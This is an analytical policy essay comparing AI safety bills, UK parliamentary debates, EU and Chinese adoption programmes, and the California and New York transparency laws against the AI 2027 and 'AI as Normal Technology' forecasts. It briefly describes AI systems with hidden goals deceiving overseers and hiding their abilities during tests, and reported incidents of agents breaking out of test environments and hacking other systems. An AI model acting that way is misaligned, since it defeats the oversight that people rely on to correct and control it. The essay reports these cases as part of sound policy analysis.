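*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious proposals before Congress by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's formal support. Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. The Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to arrange evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the House had voted the year before for a ten-year moratorium on such laws.

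| Provision | Proposal | Account of AI's future that it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of advanced models | All three | Either |
| Power to block a dangerous model | All three | Either, if officials use it rarely |
| Approval before every release | MONITOR | Neither; it needs a fear of what outsiders could do with a released model |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | SAFE AI | Mainly "AI as Normal Technology" |
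| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI | AI 2027 |
| A required level of human oversight | SAFE AI | Either |

Evaluations are the easiest to defend, because someone who expects a takeoff wants warning of it, and Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence about what AI can do. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organisations to run the tests, while SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies use them internally. The June executive order did not cover internal use. Covering it matters most to people who think a model can be dangerous before it is released.

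Governments can already block dangerous cars and medicines, so an official could want the same power over AI models without believing in superintelligence. It would not help against an open-weight model that had already been released. FRONTIER includes this power but sets no binding federal safety standards.

MONITOR goes further and would require a licence for each release. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing because it favours the largest firms. Approval before release would also do little to prevent the danger AI 2027 describes, because OpenBrain uses Agent-4 for its own research and has no need to release it. The requirement makes most sense for models like Mythos, which are dangerous because of what other people might do with them. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach official, though companies now take part voluntarily.

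Liability is suited to damage from AI that a court can trace and a company can pay for. SAFE AI would make developers liable when their models do something unintended to a third party, giving them the same reason to be careful that Narayanan and Kapoor saw among self-driving car companies. This could also deter the smaller accidents that might come before a large one. It would offer no remedy in the race ending of AI 2027, because almost nobody survives.

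The SAFE AI provision that most clearly depends on AI 2027's forecast would let the regulator make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. If hospitals and factories will take decades to adapt, as "AI as Normal Technology" argues, slowing the laboratories gives up useful progress for very little safety. The bill would also let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Narayanan might well accept that part, since he would rather regulate self-improvement than computing power. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, the revised FRONTIER Act lists AI self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk.

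SAFE AI's timetable doesn't suit its strongest provision. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Trump signed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not take effect until July 2028. Superintelligence exists by then in both endings of AI 2027. For a normal technology, 18 months would be an ordinary amount of time to set up a regulator.

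The bill's sponsors defended it in different ways. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, and Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Maloy said that companies should be able to show they had "done their homework" before their systems went into wide use, a standard a legislator might also apply to a new drug. Maloy, a Republican, could support the bill without accepting AI 2027, and another Republican might find her reasons easier to repeat than Jacobs's.

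### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Most sponsors of the three proposals will then be in the majority, and their party will decide which bills get hearings and votes. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that, before the election, some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks before the handover. Trump can still veto bills the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house.

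Observers disagree about how much AI affected the midterm results. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale treated AI as a newly prominent issue and expected it to top the new Congress's agenda. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer wrote that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It still judged that strong legislation had become much more likely.

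The change was clearer in campaign money than in votes. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), it reported no new donations in the quarter before the election, while funds that favour AI safety had become a major force. Members of Congress who vote for regulation now have less reason to fear being outspent.

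Candidates of both parties had campaigned mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These problems come from AI spreading through society, and voters can care about them without having heard of recursive self-improvement. The new majority can reasonably say that voters want Congress to act on AI, but it would find it harder to claim that they had asked for limits on how fast models improve. However, a Transformer poll published in early December found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

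## Britain, the European Union and China

On 22 January 2026 a member of Britain's House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, asked a minister about AI 2027 by name. Peers questioned the government about advanced AI on five occasions in under four weeks, including this one, and ministers did not choose between the two accounts of AI's future in any of their answers. Elsewhere in the British government, and in Brussels and Beijing, officials were trying to get more people and firms to use AI. "AI as Normal Technology" gives good reasons for such programmes, but most of the programmes have origins that predate the essay.

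### AI 2027 in the House of Lords

Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town, a peer from the governing Labour Party, asked how ministers were preparing the country, given "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027". Lord Leong replied for the government, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament's debates. He described the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and promised to keep the House informed. He did not mention AI 2027 or say whether the government found it plausible.

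This is only the first level of traction. Pitkeathley knew the text and expected other peers to recognise its title, but Leong would probably have given the same answer to any question about the risks of AI.

Leong was no more specific with the peers who followed. Earl Russell asked what the government was setting up to keep people in control of AI systems that act on their own. Leong replied that progress had never been free of risk, mentioned the moon landing and Henry Ford, and turned to the £500 million the government was investing in British AI. He ended the session by saying that ministers must "steer the course between extremes". He was answering a question about small companies and regulation, so he was probably not thinking of the two texts. But the phrase fairly describes what ministers did all month, and Narayanan and Kapoor had advised against that kind of middle position.

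Most peers who shared the fears set out in AI 2027 did not mention the scenario. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on whether advanced AI would remain controllable. He warned that companies were racing to build machines that could improve themselves, and that superintelligence might arrive as early as 2030. Hansard records that he also thanked ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for helping him prepare his speech. In the same debate Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick credited briefings from ControlAI's policy advisers. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium, in which he and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee also thanked the group.

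By then, ControlAI had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians, according to the House of Lords Library, which wrote a briefing for Fairfax's debate. The briefing describes how an AI system might learn the wrong goals in training, deceive its overseers and hide its abilities during tests. A peer could therefore have learned most of what goes wrong with Agent-4 from the briefing. It relies on the International AI Safety Report, the AI Security Institute and an October 2025 warning from Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. It cites neither AI 2027 nor the essay. The scenario may have impressed some of the campaigners who briefed the peers, but nothing the peers said shows this.

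### The case for a moratorium and the case against

Hunt argued that each AI company felt compelled to go faster because its competitors were, and that only an international agreement could stop this. He thought one was possible because no country, including the United States and China, would gain from losing control of its military systems. Governments had also agreed to limit nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

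He thought Britain could lead, as it had on embryo research. In the 1980s a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days after fertilisation. At the time, scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days, so Britain settled the question well before it became urgent.

Some peers who took the danger seriously still opposed a moratorium, according to Hansard. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one was highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce one. He wanted the government to consult on legally requiring companies to give the AI Security Institute access to their models. The institute relied on voluntary agreements.

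Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, accepted that superintelligence might be extremely powerful and argued that the West should keep developing it for that reason. He thought whoever built it first would probably take everything, and he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it than about Western companies doing so. Readers of AI 2027 who fear China can reason in the same way. But Markham was arguing against a one-sided halt, and Hunt had proposed an international one. Markham also said that superintelligence would take far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and be much easier to hide. But in AI 2027, the leading company needs a fifth of the world's AI computing power. On 8 January, Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park had likewise said that the most advanced systems depend on scarce chip-making machines and huge data centres, which governments could monitor.

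A few peers made arguments closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's, without naming them either. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, said in Fairfax's debate that there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI and that she was more concerned about resilience. About 45,000 households in Berlin had just lost their electricity, and she pointed out that an AI flood-warning service then being tested in Northumberland would be useless without power and data.

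Baroness Kidron said AI would escape control not "because it suddenly becomes clever" but because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible and nobody could intervene in time. Her argument is very close to the emphasis in "AI as Normal Technology" on power instead of intelligence. She was mainly concerned about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and gave a new defence contract with Palantir as her example.

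### How ministers avoided choosing

Ministers used elements of both accounts, sometimes in a single answer. On 26 January Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Hunt that people were still debating the definition of superintelligence "and whether it is achievable", according to Hansard. Narayanan and Kapoor have the same doubts. She then said that the AI Security Institute would look out for "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", which implies that it might be achievable.

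Leong had said in Fairfax's debate that the government could not be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years. Leong added that five years might be too long, and that the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. Lloyd described the uncertainty in almost the same words in the moratorium debate three weeks later, so this was probably an agreed government line. Lloyd neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium.

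The British government regulated most AI at the point of use, through the bodies that already oversee medicine, finance and data protection. This approach suits a normal technology, which does good or harm when people deploy it. It does not show the influence of "AI as Normal Technology", because a Conservative government had set it out in a 2023 white paper, before the essay was published. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised something closer to what AI 2027 might suggest, binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had not published a bill by the time of these debates.

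The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said that this policy would fail against superintelligence because nobody can regulate the uses of a system more intelligent than the regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) later found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to foresee or prevent harm. This objection to the policy applies to ordinary AI too, so a minister who fully accepted "AI as Normal Technology" would still have reason to regulate developers.

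On 3 February Baroness Berger asked the government when it expected superintelligence. Leong said there was "considerable debate" and that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence would emerge within a couple of years. Lord Ranger of Northwood then said that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Leong corrected neither of them, according to Hansard. When he told Ranger he was "absolutely right", he was referring to the difficulty small AI companies have in winning government contracts.

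### Five official futures

In the same session, Markham asked whether Britain's best minds were preparing a forecast of their own. Leong replied with a list of investments. He did not mention that government scientists had drafted a set of scenarios in 2023 and were about to replace it. The Government Office for Science published the new set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Pace of adoption |
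|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Like electrification in the early 20th century |
| Open Frontier | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Like the internet in the early 21st century |
| Augmented Growth | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | Like smartphones in the 2010s |
| Transformation Economy | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | Unprecedented |
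| Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unprecedented |

Take-Off closely resembles AI 2027. In it, AI systems surpass experts from 2029, having picked up hidden goals in training, while the United States and China neglect safety in an arms race. Slow Burn, like "AI as Normal Technology", compares AI with electricity. But British officials had already included similar scenarios, called "AI on a Knife Edge" and "AI Disappoints", in the 2023 set, before either text appeared. The new set's long list of references includes neither AI 2027 nor the essay.

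The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely any of the five scenarios is. It offers them to other departments for testing policies, and a department can use them without deciding what it believes about AI's future.

However, none of the five scenarios quite matches the essay's forecast. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption even if the technology keeps improving quickly. The scientists generally assumed that more capable AI would spread faster, though they acknowledge that high capability could coexist with low adoption. The mismatch probably results from their method. In 2023 they took the 32 possible combinations of two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, removed the implausible ones and had experts vote on the remaining 13. An official who tests a policy against all five scenarios will have considered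 something like AI 2027, but may never consider very capable AI that most organisations take decades to use well.

### The Commons inquiry into AI and work

In the House of Commons, the Business and Trade Committee held an inquiry through the spring and summer. It covered how unevenly British firms were adopting AI and how this would affect productivity and jobs, according to the UK Parliament page that announced it. Nobody named AI 2027 or "AI as Normal Technology" at the first session in April or when ministers gave evidence in July. Much of what people said in those two sessions was nevertheless consistent with "AI as Normal Technology".

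The first witnesses were Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton. Lawrence objected to the committee's talk of a global AI race, which he thought distracted Britain from problems in health, social care and education. He expected the most useful innovation to come from people who know a particular job, such as a nurse who builds a tool for other nurses. He gave the example of planning officers in South Cambridgeshire who had worked with two universities on their own AI tools, at a cost he put at about £20,000. Four months later, he said, they heard an announcement that Google would solve planning across the country.

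This is the last stage in the essay's account, when organisations learn by experiment how to change their work. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Lawrence did not play down AI, which he called one of the most transformative technologies people are ever likely to see.

Hall told the Business and Trade Committee that she was among those who believe "we still have time" (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). She complained that AI companies "cry wolf all the time" and gave Anthropic's warning about its new Mythos model as an example, though she allowed that some of the caution was genuine. Within weeks, the same model had led the White House to change policy. Reasonable doubt that superintelligence is near is a poor reason to dismiss a company's warning about what a model can already do.

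Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the committee in July that "the bulk of our focus" was on adoption and diffusion. He said Britain also wanted to reach the frontier in a few fields, such as drug discovery, but did not aim to spend large sums of public money on a leading language model. Blair McDougall, the minister for small business, said firms' use of AI was often "quite widespread but quite shallow". "AI as Normal Technology" makes the same distinction between how many people use AI and how much they do with it.

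Justin Madders, a Labour member, asked which of the five scenarios for 2030 the government favoured, and whether it would regulate differently depending on the answer. McDougall said he aimed for regulation that encouraged innovation and investment, but deferred to Narayan on AI regulation. The committee moved on to workers' pay before Narayan could respond.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, pressed Narayan on the official scenarios' finding that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms". Narayan considered such harms unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. He told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain could not stop dangerous models from spreading, because Chinese developers were releasing very capable ones openly. He said the country therefore had to prepare for "resilience and hardness against these risks, rather than total containment".

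This is the choice Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The sentence is good evidence that Narayan held their view, but not that he got it from them. He gave his own reason, the spread of Chinese models, and a minister who expected superintelligence within five years could reach the same conclusion from that fact.

### Kokotajlo before the committee

By October the committee had been renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and had a new inquiry into AI safety as well as adoption. The notice of its 13 October hearing, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), listed Daniel Kokotajlo as the first witness, followed by executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and then the director of the AI Security Institute. The committee's announcement the next day, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), described "arresting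 evidence" from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns.

Five weeks later the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. For example, the government has no legal right to examine a model before release and no power to halt its deployment. Narayan had argued in July that the AI Security Institute already saw the main American models in advance because companies valued its expertise, and that a law might not improve on this. The committee accepted that the institute's work was invaluable. But it concluded that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to models, or action when officials and a company disagreed about a risk.

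Another gap concerns what companies do with a model before they release it, including how they train and contain it. In AI 2027, the danger arises at this stage. The committee had invited Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, to testify, and of all the British evidence, this comes closest to showing that the scenario's ideas affected an official recommendation. But other researchers were on the same witness list, and the committee itself pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. Kokotajlo may also have mattered more as a former OpenAI employee than as the scenario's author. The committee could only make recommendations, and Britain still had no law on the safety of the most advanced models.

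The committee also argued that Britain must spread AI throughout the economy to benefit most from it, and that this would not happen unless people trusted it. A member who believed either account could have accepted this argument. It assumes that safety rules increase trust and that trust increases adoption. This is plausible, but it might not hold if the rules greatly delayed AI tools or made them more expensive.

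### Adoption programmes in Brussels and Beijing

The European Union also promotes AI adoption while regulating the most powerful models. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025 encourages companies and public bodies to consider AI whenever they have a problem to solve, and supports its use in sectors such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing. The Commission also plans "gigafactories", very large computing centres where European developers could train advanced models. It had announced plans for both by 9 April 2025, six days before "AI as Normal Technology" was published.

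The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice adds detail on transparency. An explanatory passage in the Act lists loss of control among the possible risks, along with models that copy themselves or train other models. European legislators had therefore thought about the central mechanism of AI 2027 before the scenario appeared.

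In August 2025, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan with numerical targets for adoption. The plan calls for new kinds of intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object that such targets count users without measuring how much they use AI. The timing is again evidence against the essay's influence, because Premier Li Qiang announced an AI Plus initiative in March 2024, before the essay was published.

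Chinese officials have also warned about losing control of AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee warned in a safety framework that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. At Britain's AI summit in 2023, China and the EU had both signed the Bletchley declaration, which called for urgent work on risks including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Hall told the Commons committee that China was "acting as the good guy" because it supported the United Nations' work on AI governance while the United States opposed regulation. Such statements are easy for a government to make, and they don't show how Chinese officials would treat a dangerous Chinese model.

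All three governments were promoting AI adoption before April 2025, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that many people already shared their view. An official in Brussels or Beijing may since have found the essay useful for defending a programme, which would be a modest influence. Showing greater influence would require a provision that appeared only after the essay and followed its particular reasoning, or an official who credited it.

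Governments also have a reason, unrelated to either text, to promote AI adoption. Britain and the EU have few companies that can compete with the leading American laboratories, and American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. Governments in that position can sensibly concentrate on using AI whatever their officials think about superintelligence, but how well this works depends on which account is right. In the British scenarios, China gains on the United States in Slow Burn because it is good at deploying technology on a large scale, while in Take-Off the United States controls access to the most important systems.

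## What the two teams agreed in November 2025, and the transparency laws that match it

A government that cannot tell which account of AI is right might begin with the policies that both teams support. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of AI 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor of "AI as Normal Technology", published a joint statement in Asterisk on 12 November 2025. Five of its eleven points are forecasts and six are policies. California already had a law requiring some of what those policies call for, and New York and the European Union have similar rules, but Congress has passed no such law.

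### Two debates and a workshop

According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland and Kapoor had agreed in their May 2025 debate that policymakers should make AI companies reveal more about what their models can do, and should prepare government for shocks such as sudden job losses.

Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated a month later, in Bankless' *AI Debate* (2025). Both expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, since in AI 2027 the economy changes only after superintelligence arrives. But Narayanan worried that the scenario could help cause the arms race it describes, because each country might race assuming the other would. Kokotajlo said that if he regretted AI 2027 on his deathbed, this would probably be why. He was gambling that the companies would soon use the argument about China anyway, and that an early warning would do more good than harm.

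They also disagreed about where to intervene. Kokotajlo wanted to act before any company had an "army of superintelligences", because he thought politicians would give such a company whatever it asked for. Narayanan relied more on the organisations that use AI. He cited Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information. Because of such cases, he said, firms were deploying even simple chatbots slowly, and a start-up had begun to sell insurance against chatbot mistakes.

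According to the Limitless Podcast transcript, Kokotajlo said he would give up and retire once the companies had superintelligence and were using it to lobby the government. Narayanan said he would do so sooner, if national policy came to revolve around a race to AGI.

In July the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on AI that automates AI research. Larsen, Kapoor and the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. Over two days they looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

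The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. It describes several ways automation might proceed. In one, AI does a growing share of the research and each gain brings the next one sooner. In another, the work that AI cannot do limits the overall speed, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If people still have to do a fifth of the work, research can go at most five times as fast (1 ÷ 0.2), even if AI does the rest instantly. To reach the multiplier of 50 in AI 2027, the human share would have to fall to 2%. But while people still do half the work, research can at most double in speed, so someone who expects an explosion later can predict much the same progress for now as someone who does not.

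Later evidence may not settle the question either. Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away results that seemed to favour the other. For example, if a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one person sees a lasting bottleneck while another sees poor software that someone will soon fix.

Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft of the joint statement, drawing on conversations at the workshop and elsewhere. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views.

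### The five forecasts

The teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that, until then, most people whose tasks AI takes over will find other tasks, and industries will hand work to AI gradually as they come to trust it. They also agree that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be a normal technology.

This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because strong AGI by definition matches top humans at nearly everything, and hardly anyone would call that normal. Each team has mainly accepted what would follow if the other were right. Narayanan and Kapoor write that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. But they do not think a company can build it in a laboratory, because the system would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. The AI 2027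 team added a footnote saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

Both teams thought AI might beat the best humans by 2027 or 2028 on every capability test that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had cited for their leading 2025 models. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such tests and expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 team accepts a gap between test results and performance at work but thinks it is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do. It treats some of the tests as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

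But none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected that in early 2029 most people would have jobs and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. AI's mathematical breakthroughs have already undercut the forecast about science.

The two teams also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI 2027 team agreed "only barely", according to Asterisk, since the median forecasts were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's agreement offered officials little reassurance, because he still gave strong AGI even odds of arriving by 2030.

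The remaining forecast is that AI will be at least as important as the internet. This is nearly all that Narayanan and Kapoor predict, while the AI 2027 team expects AI to become far more important than that.

### Six policies, supported for different reasons

Both teams consider alignment unsolved and want more research on it, including on how to read a model's reasoning and internal workings. They expect AI systems to keep having faults that tests often miss, so they want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and limit its power. Only the AI 2027 team considers solving alignment essential, because it doubts that these limits would hold against superhuman AI.

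In the June debate Kokotajlo had called research on control "great" but predicted that AI companies would not do enough of it. Narayanan replied that hospitals and law firms would have to develop methods suited to their own work. He conceded that if capabilities improved much faster than he expected and control research did not, "then yeah, then we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic with another 15 years to prepare.

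Neither team would let today's AI autonomously control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's position follows from their general approach to safety, and Narayanan thinks a society that let AI own wealth would already have lost. The AI 2027 team is less categorical about the future and might hand over important decisions once someone had rigorously shown that a system was aligned or adequately controlled.

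The statement says developers of the most advanced models should be legally required to disclose their safety measures. It also calls for independent auditors to test the models during and after training, and for legal protection for outside researchers who study them. The AI 2027 team has an urgent reason to want this, because the events it fears take place inside one company. Narayanan and Kapoor can want the same information even if progress is slow, because regulators and firms that use AI need to know how it fails.

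Stronger protection for whistleblowers serves the same purposes. In AI 2027, the public learns about Agent-4 only because someone leaks a memo to a newspaper. Most existing protections cover people who report illegal conduct, as Toner and colleagues point out, but a company could lose control of its research without breaking any law.

Both teams also want governments to employ more people who understand AI. These experts could test models for threats to national security and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot provide themselves. Coordination probably matters most to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want defences throughout society. People who expect a takeoff need the same experts to notice when it has begun.

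Both teams endorsed the diffusion of AI through the economy, but for different reasons. In the AI 2027 team's scenario, the danger begins when a company uses its own models privately, whereas public products at least show people what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does good only through diffusion. Both teams add that defenders can use AI against cyberattacks, and that they do not want anyone "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

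The last policy concerns what the statement calls a secret intelligence explosion. The teams disagree about whether automated research would bring rapid gains in capability, but they agree that such gains would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic if made in secret. They also agree that the public should quickly get information about new capabilities, safety incidents and test results.

This point is narrower than its wording suggests. The teams object to secrecy, and they don't advise governments on what to do if they find an intelligence explosion under way. Their statement also leaves out limits on releasing models, open-weight models, chip export controls and any deliberate slowdown. The teams could hardly have agreed on all of these. Kapoor and Narayanan call export controls a modest measure on which reasonable people can disagree, but they argue against licences and limits on open-weight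 models. Kokotajlo's team later proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code

California's law, SB 53, most closely matches the joint statement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first US state law specifically about the safety of the most advanced models. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

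Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law sets no safety standard, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in *SB 53* (2025), so a company with a weak plan could comply by describing it honestly and carrying it out.

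New York's legislature originally wanted more than disclosure. In June 2025 it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. In March 2026 the legislature replaced most of it with a text close to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

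The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which are binding and carry much larger fines.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations | More than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, for presumed systemic risk |
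| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
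| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply from August 2025 and fines from August 2026, under the Act as adopted |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the American revenue threshold. The training threshold could become a poor indicator of danger if companies learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

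New York went further than California in a few ways. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the companies, to administer the law. A large developer may not operate in the state without filing a statement that names its owners and contacts. This is a form of registration, and the office does not have to approve each model. But the amended act has no section on whistleblowers, while California protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents.

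Neither state requires the independent audits that both teams want, and both states' laws allow more secrecy than the teams would like. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, but the summaries are confidential. California lets developers propose a different reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to any change.

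Quarterly reports would be slow in the world of AI 2027. OpenBrain's research runs at 10 times normal speed in June and July 2027 and at 25 times in August, so 45 months' worth of normal algorithmic progress would occur between reports on 1 June and 1 September. If research continues at anything like its present speed, quarterly summaries could be quite useful.

The states' incident-reporting rules might catch the same danger sooner. Both laws require a developer to report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenBrain has only circumstantial evidence about Agent-4. In California, it could argue that it had not yet discovered an incident, but New York's 72-hour reporting period begins once a company knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

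Toner and colleagues found that SB 53 and the EU code do little to reveal how far companies have automated their own research. They suggest tracking other indicators, such as the size of the tasks companies delegate to AI and the gap between their internal and public models. They also warn that the AI Act may not reach a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

There is little evidence that either team influenced these laws. California's legislators had passed the stricter bill, and the EU had adopted the AI Act, before AI 2027 or "AI as Normal Technology" appeared. The Assembly committee attributes SB 53's content to the governor's experts. It lists three advocacy groups as sponsors and singles out Anthropic among the supporters, but names neither team. The teams published their joint statement six weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. They endorsed similar duties in it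 but did not mention the law.

California's influence on New York, by contrast, is easy to document. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that most of the amendments to the RAISE Act brought it into line with SB 53.

### Why Congress did not follow

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that even measures both sides supported, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action. They blamed decades of accumulated procedure and a system in which too many people can block a decision. They argued that these problems make resilience especially hard, because Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and many other organisations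 have to strengthen their own defences. A president can restrict an AI company without any of this, so restrictions become tempting even when they are less effective.

Their explanation fits resilience better than transparency. A disclosure law requires one statute and affects a few rich companies, several of which already publish much of the information, and two states have passed one.

The White House was also trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March he was urging Congress to override such laws. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft combined disclosure duties with such an override, so a member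 of Congress who favoured disclosure could still have good reason to oppose it.

Other bills combined the agreed measures with more controversial ones. The FRONTIER Act would require reports on internal use and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much like New York's, but it would also let the government suspend a model. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 is closer to the joint statement. It would require companies to report an internal model that showed, without being prompted, that it could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

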